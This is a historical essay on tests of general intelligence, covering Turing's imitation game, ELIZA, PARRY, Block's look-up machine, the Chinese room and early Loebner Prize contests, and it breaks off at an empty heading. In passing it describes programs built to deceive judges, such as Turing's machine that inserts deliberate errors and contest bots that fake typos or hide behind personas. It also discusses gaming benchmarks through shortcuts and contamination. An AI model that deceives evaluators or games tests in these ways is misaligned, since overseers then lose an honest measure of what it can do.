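# The Turing test, few-shot learning and benchmark averages as tests of general intelligence: a history

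## What a proxy for general intelligence is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers dispute the exact definition and whether any existing system meets it. Nobody can observe general intelligence directly, so people have to infer it from how a system does on particular tasks. A proxy is a measurable result that serves as evidence for something nobody can measure directly.

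Since 1950, researchers have relied on three proxies in particular: passing as human in a typed conversation, learning a new task from a few examples without further training, and matching the average human on standardised tests. Each once looked like good evidence of general intelligence. Machines then began to succeed at all three, and most researchers stopped relying on the proxies, though not always for that reason.

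### Where the term came from

In a 1958 lecture, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would soon handle the same range of problems as the human mind. By the end of the 1960s, as Roitblat recounts in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), most of the field had turned to specific problems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research funding agency, reinforced this shift in the late 1980s by adopting the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public data for building models, and scoring on data that the models had not seen. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) trace the modern benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems, to that decision. They find it ironic that researchers now cite benchmark scores to support the claims about general intelligence that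 the framework had moved the field away from.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud was writing about arms races and defined the term to cover systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could do the work of a human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. For Gubrud, such systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running a factory or planning a battle.

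Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a less provocative title than their working one, "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he emailed friends for ideas and Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. The book came out under that title in 2005. The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper, which Goertzel learned of only later.

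In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the popularity of the term "artificial general intelligence" partly to frustration with single-purpose projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Some researchers thought such projects had drawn the field away from its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a way of belittling everyone who worked on narrower problems.

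### Why nobody can measure it directly

Goertzel himself points out that no real system is completely general, since every system will be better at some problems than at others, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter once collected some 70 definitions of it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, arguing in Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist in machines or in people. In her view, different problems call for different abilities, and some of those abilities work against each other, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but plan badly.

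Even with a settled definition, general intelligence would be hard to test. "Most or all cognitive tasks" is an open-ended range, and any test contains a finite number of them, so a tester always has to argue from a sample to the tasks outside it. Researchers have proposed many such samples, but according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, both suggested that AGI had arrived. The society notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

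### The inference from a pass

Every proxy for general intelligence relies on the same short argument:

1. The system passes the test.
2. Only a generally intelligent system could pass it.
3. So the system is generally intelligent.

The argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. People can usually check the first premise, that the system passed the test, once they agree on what counts as a pass. No number of passes can establish the second, that only a generally intelligent system could pass, because it is a claim about every other way a system might pass.

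If that premise is weakened to "a generally intelligent system would pass", the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. This is Roitblat's main complaint about AI testing. He compares it to inferring who took the cookies from an empty jar. His better illustration is an old puzzle in which two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard, and the remaining 62 squares must be covered with 31 dominoes of two squares each. A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. A person might notice that each domino must cover one red and one black square, but the two removed squares were the same colour, so the covering is impossible. Both would answer "no", and someone who saw only the answers could not tell which method had been used. On a larger board, the computer would have to search again, while the argument from colours would still hold.

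A version of the second premise is much safer for human test-takers. At the start of the twentieth century, the Paris schools asked the psychologist Alfred Binet to find pupils who would need extra help. He could not test intelligence directly, so he and Théodore Simon looked for indicators such as memory, language skills and the ability to follow directions. These worked fairly well because people who do well on one set of mental tasks tend to do well on others, a pattern that many psychologists attribute to a common factor they call *g*. Vocabulary size is some evidence of a child's general ability, provided that the child grew up with the language of the test, but it is almost no evidence of a computer program's, because the program's designers determine its vocabulary. Whether abilities go together in machines as they do in people is still unknown, and a tester who gives a machine a human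 exam assumes that they do.

How a system passes a test matters even if general intelligence is defined purely by performance. Calling a system generally intelligent under that definition still implies that it can do the many tasks that were not on the test, and how it did the tested ones is among the best clues to whether it can. Some researchers would object that the mechanism is irrelevant. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind, lead author of a 2023 scheme for grading AI systems, told Scientific American that her group chose to look at what a system can do and not at how it does it. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands that a machine think as people do, but it does not support the second premise.

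### A worked example

In practice, people usually hold that a narrow system probably could not pass a given test, rather than that *only* a general one could. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, how strongly a pass supports generality then depends heavily on how unlikely a narrow system is to pass.

If 100 of 1,000 imaginary AI systems are generally intelligent and the other 900 are narrow, a system picked at random has a 10% chance of being general. If general systems pass a test 90% of the time and narrow ones pass it 5% of the time, 90 general systems and 45 narrow ones pass. Two thirds of these 135 systems are general, so passing raises the probability that a system is general from 10% to about 67%.

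Now suppose someone finds a trick that lets narrow systems pass 60% of the time. The same 90 general systems pass, but so do 540 narrow ones, and a pass raises the probability that a system is general to only about 14%.

| Chance that a narrow system passes | General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Chance that a system that passed is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
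| 60% | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

In the last row the test is worthless as evidence, although general systems do exactly as well on it as before. The calculation is shorter in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{general} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{narrow} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{narrow})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{general})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{narrow})}$$

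The starting odds are 1 to 9. The original test multiplies them by 18 (90% divided by 5%), which gives 2 to 1. With the trick in circulation, the multiplier drops to 1.5, so the odds become 1 to 6.

The numbers are invented, but these conclusions also hold for real tests. The starting probability matters a great deal. Someone who starts at 1% reaches only about 15% after a pass on the original test, so two people can accept the same result and still disagree about what it means. A failure remains informative even when the trick makes a pass uninformative, because a system that fails has less than a 3% chance of being general. A second test helps only if it fails in different ways from the first. Two passes on independent tests of the original quality would raise the probability to about 97%, but two tests that the same trick can beat are hardly better than one.

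### What can separate a score from the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955. Researchers can check it by looking at the structure of the scores or at what the scores predict, but the two checks can disagree. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that they gave opposite results on the same set of economic benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers often report a benchmark result as if it were the ability itself, for example by describing a good score on a mathematics benchmark as "mathematical reasoning". *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that a high score on a test of "intelligence" with low construct validity may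 be irrelevant or even misleading.

Freiesleben and Zezulka express the point as a formula, $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$. Measurements $M$ of a set of models $F$ support an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$, and the more abstract the inference, the stronger the assumptions must be. To conclude that a model will do about as well on further questions of the same kind, a researcher needs little more than a large random sample of questions the model has not seen. To conclude that it has some hidden general ability, the researcher also needs a theory of that ability and evidence that the questions represent it. A test of such an ability can go wrong by leaving out part of it, or by letting something irrelevant affect the score, as when convoluted wording makes a mathematics exam partly a test of reading. The irrelevant factor can raise scores as well as lower them, which makes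 it hard to spot.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. It violates the requirement that the model has not seen the questions. Any published test is always at risk, because developers train language models on text from the web.

A shortcut is a way of getting right answers without using the ability the test is supposed to measure. The trick in the worked example was a shortcut. Contamination makes one kind of shortcut possible, which is recall, but a model can also find a shortcut in questions that are new to it. For example, the right answers may tend to be worded differently from the wrong ones.

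Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. François Chollet, who designed a well-known set of puzzles for testing AI, has observed much the same in his field, where developers who optimise for one metric tend to find shortcuts and sacrifice whatever the metric leaves out. A proxy for general intelligence becomes vulnerable to this when a good score brings money or prestige.

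A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that it no longer tells them apart. One example is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits that researchers once used to try out new methods. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87%, and researchers consider the benchmark essentially solved. Nobody infers from this that the models are intelligent, only that they can read digits.

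The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Musser describes this pattern, without using the name, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), writing that the field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart after programs won at chess and at Go, and again after chatbots arrived. People disagree about whether the field was evading these results or learning from them.

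### The precedent of chess

People treated chess as a proxy for general intelligence before they used any of these three. Strong human players tend to have good foresight, memory and judgement, so it was natural to suppose that a machine would need them too. Roitblat recalls that, as late as 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that winning at chess would take general intelligence.

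A chess program chooses its moves by searching a tree. The current position is the trunk, each legal move is a branch, and each possible reply is a further branch. The program follows the branches some way ahead, gives each position at the far end a numerical score, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. Chess suits this method unusually well because the rules fix every legal move, both players see the whole board, and luck plays no part. People worked out that chess could be represented this way. After that, progress depended on better ways of searching the tree and on faster computers.

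In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM had built the machine to play chess, and it could do nothing else. It won fairly, with no leaked answers or weakness in the rules to exploit, but the inference to general intelligence failed because the second premise was false. In the terms of the worked example, people had put a narrow system's chance of winning near zero, when with enough computing power it was close to one. They could also see why it won, since engineers had written the search. When a system learns its own methods from data, observers cannot find the explanation in the design in the same way and have to find it by experiment.

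### Three reasons for dropping a proxy

Chess is one proxy that researchers dropped because a machine passed the test yet plainly lacked the wider abilities that people had expected to come with success. The evidence against such a proxy consists of the pass and a list of ordinary things that the successful system cannot do.

A test is gamed when scores rise because developers, or the training process, have exploited something about that particular test, such as leaked questions, a predictable format or inattentive judges. Researchers usually detect gaming by building a fresh version of the same test, because a gamed score drops when the details change. Deep Blue's chess skill, by contrast, would have carried over to a new opponent. A gamed test may have been measuring something worthwhile, in which case researchers can repair it instead of abandoning it.

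Critics can also judge a proxy invalid before any machine has come close to passing it. A thought experiment is enough if it describes how a system without general intelligence could pass in principle. This kind of objection is easy to ignore while machines are still failing, because it has no practical consequences yet.

More than one of these reasons can apply to the same test, and researchers may abandon it for different reasons. The date of an objection helps to distinguish them. Someone who rejects a test only after a machine has passed it may have learned something from the pass or may simply be unwilling to accept the result, and it can be hard for others to tell which. An objection published decades earlier cannot be a reaction to the machine's success.

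## Turing's imitation game and the arguments over it, 1950–1990

Objections to the Turing test appeared long before any machine came close to passing it. The British mathematician Alan Turing, who had set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, answered nine of them in the paper that introduced the test. Philosophers and psychologists raised several more over the next forty years.

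### How the game works

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a party game for three people, which he called the imitation game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator asks them questions to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Asked about his hair, he might reply that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help because the man can say the same. Both players type their answers so that their voices don't give them away.

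Turing then put a machine in the man's place. He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. Later in the paper the machine's opponent is a man, and most people since have ignored the players' sex. In the usual modern form, the three-party test, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine at once and has to pick the human.

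Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" because he thought it would turn into an argument about words. If ordinary usage fixed the meanings of "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he considered absurd. The Oxford English Dictionary of the day also contrasted a machine with a being that has "life, consciousness and will", which made "thinking machine" close to a contradiction. The game avoided this problem and separated intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise it for failing to shine in beauty competitions.

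Turing asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" in the game, not whether the computers of 1950 would. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. Turing could therefore reduce his question to whether one such computer, suitably enlarged and programmed, could play the game satisfactorily.

### The criterion and the forecast

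Later in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This forecast is the source of the pass mark often attributed to Turing, fooling 30% of judges. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that it was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion.

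The criterion compares two error rates, so it has no fixed pass mark. If interrogators choose wrongly in 40% of games between a man and a woman, they must also choose wrongly in 40% of games with the machine. A machine that fooled them in only 30% of games would fulfil the forecast but fail the test. The three-party version has no man-woman game for comparison, so the natural standard is the 50% an interrogator would score by guessing, which is well below the 70% in the forecast.

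The psychologist Robert Abelson later turned the comparison into an experimental procedure. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) quotes it at length. Interrogators first play with people only, to establish how often they are right. The experimenter then substitutes the program for one of the players without telling the interrogators. The program succeeds if the interrogators do better than chance in both sets of games and their success rates don't reliably differ. A program imitating a man could fail by being either too easy or too hard to tell from the woman, since in Abelson's terms it could be "too male" or "not male enough".

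### Why conversation seemed to cover everything

An interrogator can ask about anything that people can put into words, whereas a chess program faces only chess positions. Turing wrote that question and answer seemed suitable for introducing almost any field of human endeavour. In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a chess move. The imaginary witness declines to write the sonnet and takes about 30 seconds to give the sum as 105621, which is wrong by 100.

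The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions. Turing compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. It is hard to see how anyone could prepare a machine for each of these questions in advance.

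Descartes had made much the same argument in 1637, but he expected machines to fail. He granted that a machine might utter words, or cry out when touched, but thought it could never arrange its words to reply appropriately to everything said in its presence. He held that reason is a universal instrument, while a machine needs a special arrangement of its parts for each action. This is the best case for the premise that only a generally intelligent system could pass, because a system built for one thing should fail if the questions can be about anything.

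The game's weakness is that the interrogator can ask only a few of the possible questions. A five-minute game has time for 15 exchanges of 20 seconds each. A system that passes has coped with only those 15, so the freedom to ask anything makes the test harder only if the interrogator chooses the questions well.

The founders of AI nevertheless used Turing's idea to define their subject. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the Dartmouth summer workshop, which helped establish the field. They described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. In the early 1960s Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, editors of an early collection of AI papers, wrote that Turing's test had flaws but was the best anyone had proposed.

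### A thought experiment or a design for a contest

In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Bernardo Gonçalves (2024) argues that Turing wrote his 1950 paper to answer particular critics and did not mean it as a design for a practical trial. Much of his evidence is chronological. In a 1948 report, Turing had described an imitation game based on chess. He thought that learning languages would be more impressive, as "the most human of these activities", but doubted that a machine without sense organs or the ability to move around could do it. He nevertheless based the 1950 version of the game on conversation.

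In between, three critics had challenged him. In a book published in June 1949, the physicist Douglas Hartree quoted Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The same month, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson declared that he would not accept that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". He also treated speech as what separates people from other animals. At a seminar in Manchester in October, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that machines can automate any art as far as people can specify its rules, so a chess-playing machine would not impress him. Nobody can write down the rules of good conversation as they can for chess. By moving to conversation, Turing took up a task at which Jefferson and Polanyi thought machines were sure to fail.

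Gonçalves also finds a source for the second player in Jefferson's discussion of the mechanical tortoises built by the neurophysiologist Grey Walter. Jefferson imagined a real tortoise finding one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate", and thought that sex hormones produced behaviour that no automaton could reproduce. Turing's 1950 game includes a real woman to expose the impostor, while his versions of 1948, 1951 and 1952 have no such player.

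The paper's form also fits this reading, since only about three of its 28 pages set out the game, while more than 18 deal with objections and with machines that learn. Turing varies the pairing of players, at one point using two machines, and never says how many interrogators an experiment would need. Gonçalves compares these variations to what the physicist Ernst Mach called the basic method of thought experiments, varying the conditions step by step in the imagination. Robin Gandy, Turing's student and friend, remembered the paper as propaganda and recalled Turing reading parts of it aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

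The chronology is good evidence that Turing chose conversation because of his critics, but weaker evidence that he did not expect anyone to play the game. He specified five minutes and an average interrogator, and he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves reads this as a rhetorical call for research on learning machines. But a thought experiment can be carried out once the equipment exists, and Turing may well have wanted both the thought experiment and the real one.

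In a later article, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Gonçalves adds that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. He cites Turing's warning in 1951 that arranging a machine's experiences to produce a structure fixed in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". On this view, the prize contests that began in 1991 never ran Turing's test. Turing's 1950 paper is less strict. In it, he answers the objection that perfect arithmetic would give a machine away by saying that a machine "programmed for playing the game" would deliberately introduce mistakes to confuse the interrogator. Turing evidently allowed some preparation and trickery, though he might not have accepted a machine that relied on them entirely.

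### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the program ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first chatbot. Weizenbaum (1966) explained how it worked in *ELIZA*, hoping that readers would stop finding it marvellous.

ELIZA scans a typed sentence from left to right for keywords, and a higher-ranked keyword displaces one already found. It keeps only one phrase, using commas and full stops as boundaries. It then tries the patterns attached to the keyword until one fits. One pattern looks for "you" followed later by "me", and splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A matching rule drops the first part and puts the third into a stock phrase, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The program would do the same with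 any other words in place of "hate".

If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or returns to something from earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, a woman mentions that her boyfriend made her come to the session, and much later types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA finds no keyword there, so it uses a stored line and asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come. The reply looks like insight into what she has just typed.

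ELIZA's rules sit in a separate script, and the best-known script imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a psychiatrist is allowed to seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for it, and so supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks.

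Weizenbaum wrote that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he called this a "striking form of Turing's test", though he ran no controlled trial and reported no success rate. Gonçalves thinks much of the test's bad reputation comes from this reinterpretation. Turing had asked whether a machine could learn enough to hold a human conversation. Weizenbaum showed that people will credit a machine with intelligence on very little evidence, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect. Turing knew about this tendency, having written in 1948 that whether we see intelligence in something depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He still made his interrogators average people, whose only protection against it was their choice of questions.

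### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist working in Stanford's computer science department, tested a similar program in formal experiments. PARRY simulated a paranoid patient in a first interview. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how it worked. PARRY checked each sentence for patterns classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a number representing anger, and a physical threat raised one representing fear. A third number, for mistrust, depended on the other two. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. PARRY then picked a ready-made reply from lists, according to the topic and the current levels. With anger high and the others moderate, it might answer "Do you know what you are doing?" A strong version simulated delusions about the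 Mafia, while a weak one simulated only suspicion.

In the 1971 experiment, eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype. After every reply, they rated how paranoid the patient seemed, from 0 to 9. Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts. None of them knew that one patient was a program, although some interviewers suspected it. Of the 41 pairs of final ratings, 15 rated PARRY as more paranoid, 20 rated the real patient as more paranoid, and 6 were tied. Colby and colleagues concluded that the simulation was successful.

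Despite the overall balance, raters judged the two versions differently. Of the strong version's 17 raters, 11 rated it more paranoid than the patient, but only 4 of the weak version's 24 did. Colby and colleagues were pleased, with reason, that their adjustments had moved the ratings in the intended direction. But much of the overall resemblance comes from averaging a version that was more paranoid than the patients with one that was less so. A member of the team also helped the program by correcting the interviewers' spelling before their messages reached it.

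The choice of a paranoid patient also mattered because clinicians could attribute the program's errors to illness. When PARRY gave an irrelevant answer about gangsters, the interviewing psychiatrist suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. Three clinicians had read the same sort of lapse in earlier versions as a sign of brain damage.

In the 1972 experiment, Colby and Hilf told the judges that one of two interviews was with a computer and asked them to say which. They posted pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right (51%). They also posted transcripts to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, thinking that computer scientists might be better at spotting a program. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right (48%). Both groups did about as well as chance, and well below the 70% in Turing's forecast.

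This still differed from Turing's test. The judges could only read, so they lacked the main strength of the viva voce, the chance to follow up a suspicious answer. Colby and Hilf had also kept the program secret from the psychiatrists who asked the questions, so that they would not ask "irrelevant" ones, which were the most likely to expose it. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves. In a later experiment by Colby's group, ten psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY and tried to tell them apart. Five got it right, but with only ten judges, that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%.

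### A machine that looks up its replies

ELIZA and PARRY suggested that a limited program could do well with a limited range of questions. Some critics argued that even a conversation on unrestricted subjects would prove nothing. In 1956 McCarthy and Shannon pointed out that a machine could in principle play the imitation game by looking up every answer in "a suitable dictionary". The philosopher Ned Block developed the idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

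Block imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that fits into a test of fixed length, say an hour, and store the list in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with everything said so far. The machine would answer sensibly throughout the test just by searching the list, and any intelligence in the replies would be the programmers' own. Block concluded that the ability to converse sensibly is not enough for intelligence, because how a system produces its replies matters too.

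The list would have to be extremely large. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about $2^n$ sensible texts of $n$ characters. Suppose the interrogator averages 100 characters a minute, including pauses to read the replies. To save space, the machine could store just one reply for each series of questions.

| Typed by the interrogator | Time taken | Possible series of questions |
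|---|---|---|
| 21 characters | 13 seconds | $2 \times 10^6$ |
| 266 characters | under 3 minutes | $10^{80}$ |
| 500 characters | 5 minutes | $10^{150}$ |
| 6,000 characters | 1 hour | $10^{1806}$ |

A table covering a five-minute conversation would need about $10^{150}$ entries, or $10^{70}$ for every atom in the observable universe. Shannon's lowest estimate for English, about 0.6 bits per character, would still give $10^{90}$ entries. Both figures leave out nonsense, which an interrogator could also type. The computer in Turing's forecast, with its $10^9$ binary digits, could hold about two million replies of 100 characters at five bits each. It would run out of room at around 21 characters of conversation, the length of "Where did you grow up".

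The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this explosion to defend the test. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he argued that the laws of physics limit a look-up machine to conversations too short to count as a Turing test. Even if the table for a longer conversation could be stored, it would take up so much space that the machine could not fetch its replies in time, because no signal travels faster than light.

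Block had expected this kind of answer. His claim was about what the word "intelligence" means, so his machine only had to be conceivable. His argument works against anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to pass the test. Shieber's reply defends the more modest claim that passing is good *evidence* of intelligence, because a trick that no one could ever carry out does not weaken that evidence.

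A machine that can't store every possible conversation has to generate its replies by a more compact method, but that method may still fall well short of general intelligence. The machine also only has to handle the conversations that interrogators are likely to have. PARRY could rely on short lists of replies because its interviewers asked what psychiatrists usually ask.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle had attacked the test on different grounds in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches shapes according to the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running the right program cannot be enough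 for understanding.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His opponents say this assumes what he set out to prove, because someone who had memorised such a vast set of rules might be running a second system that understands Chinese, even if the English speaker had no access to what it understood.

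Searle's Chinese room argument has little bearing on the Turing test as a proxy for AGI, whichever side is right. Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a person's and asks whether there is understanding behind them. Most researchers define AGI by what a system can do, and a room that could answer any question as well as an educated Chinese speaker would already have much of that ability. Jefferson had raised a similar issue in 1949 with his demand for "thoughts and emotions felt", and Turing replied that we usually credit other people with thought because of how they behave, as a polite convention.

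### Questions that depend on having lived as a human

Block and Searle worried that something without real intelligence might pass the Turing test. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that intelligent machines would fail it unless they had lived as human beings.

French pointed to the associations that people form unconsciously. An interrogator could ask the contestants to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal from 0 to 10. Nobody has learnt the answer, but people's ratings would tend to agree because the sound of the word calls up similar associations. The interrogator could survey a group of people beforehand and see which contestant's answers came closer to theirs. Reaction times would work too, since people recognise "butter" as a word faster when they have just seen "bread". French thought that a machine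 could match these patterns only if it had experienced the world with a body and a history like ours. He also argued that banning such questions could not make the test fair, because no clear line separates them from other questions.

He compared the test to one devised by philosophers on an island where the only flying creatures are seagulls. They decide that something can fly if they cannot tell it apart from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passed would certainly fly, but aeroplanes, helicopters and bats would all fail.

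French's point makes failure weak evidence against general intelligence. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 systems are generally intelligent, and that only 5% of those, and none of the narrow ones, pass a test using French's questions. A pass is then conclusive. But 95 of the 995 systems that fail are generally intelligent, so a failure lowers the probability that a system is generally intelligent only from 10% to about 9.5%. Turing had recognized the general problem. He admitted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once through slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that machines might think very differently from people. He called this objection "a very strong one" but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well.

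French's argument also depends on the factual claim that only a human life can supply these associations. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney challenged that claim in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*. He answered a sample of French's own questions with a simple program that used a search engine to count how often words occurred together across some 350 million web pages. The program gave reasonable answers without having a body, because the text contained enough of the associations of the people who wrote it.

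## Turing test contests and the Winograd schemas, 1991–2022

The Turing test became a public contest in 1991, and the results helped turn AI researchers against it. The winning programs relied largely on tricks that ELIZA had used 25 years earlier. Over the next two decades, while machines were still failing the test, most researchers gave it up as a goal.

### The first Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded an annual prize for the most human-like program. The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Shieber (1994), who was one of the referees, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. He thought the prize was a mistake, though he later defended the Turing test itself against Block's look-up machine.

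The prize committee, which included Weizenbaum, knew that no program could pass an unrestricted test. It therefore let each player, human or machine, choose a single topic. The judges had to keep to that topic and talk as they naturally would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The organisers found the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computing. Each judge ranked the players from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people. The program with the best average rank won $1,500.

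Six programs took part. Four people were due to compete against them, but equipment failures left only two. The organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet the press's deadlines. On average, the judges ranked both people above every program. But five of the ten judges classed the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human, and a newspaper reported that a computer had fooled half the panel. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer, one of them because they thought no human would know that much about him.

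The scoring rules may have caused some of the mistakes. The judges knew that at least two players were human, so they were supposed to classify at least two as human. Because only two of the players were human, a judge who ranked a program among the two most humanlike had to misclassify it. The contest's organiser, Robert Epstein, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two of the eight cases where a judge took a program for a person.

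### The tricks that won

Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", which is a style rather than a subject. His program mostly repeated the judges' words back to them, as ELIZA had. When one judge complained about the weather and asked for a joke, it repeated part of the request after the words "Why do you need to tell me". It also turned "aren't you" into "aren't i". A judge could take such replies for whimsy, though they would have looked like faults in a conversation about Burgundy wine.

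Shieber gave the name "PARRY's finesse" to the tactic of giving a program a persona that excuses its lapses. PARRY was a program whose lapses psychiatrists had put down to paranoia. Weizenbaum had mocked it in 1974 by announcing a simulation of a patient who never responds, which would run on a typewriter with no computer attached. In 1991 a program used the same tactic by posing as a seven-year-old, and one judge believed it.

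The ban on trickery also protected the programs. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program later repeated it word for word. Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this. They also forbade Weintraub's second idea, to keep repeating the same question.

Programmers also imitated human typing, and Shieber lists random typing errors among the tricks that the contest rewarded. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the rules eventually controlled typing speed so that judges could not identify programs by their overly fast answers.

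The organisers lifted the limit on topics in 1995, but programs could still steer the conversation. The 1997 winner, CONVERSE, output strong opinions about President Clinton and guests he had received at the White House the night before. It narrowly beat a program whose persona was a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island.

### Shieber's case against the prize

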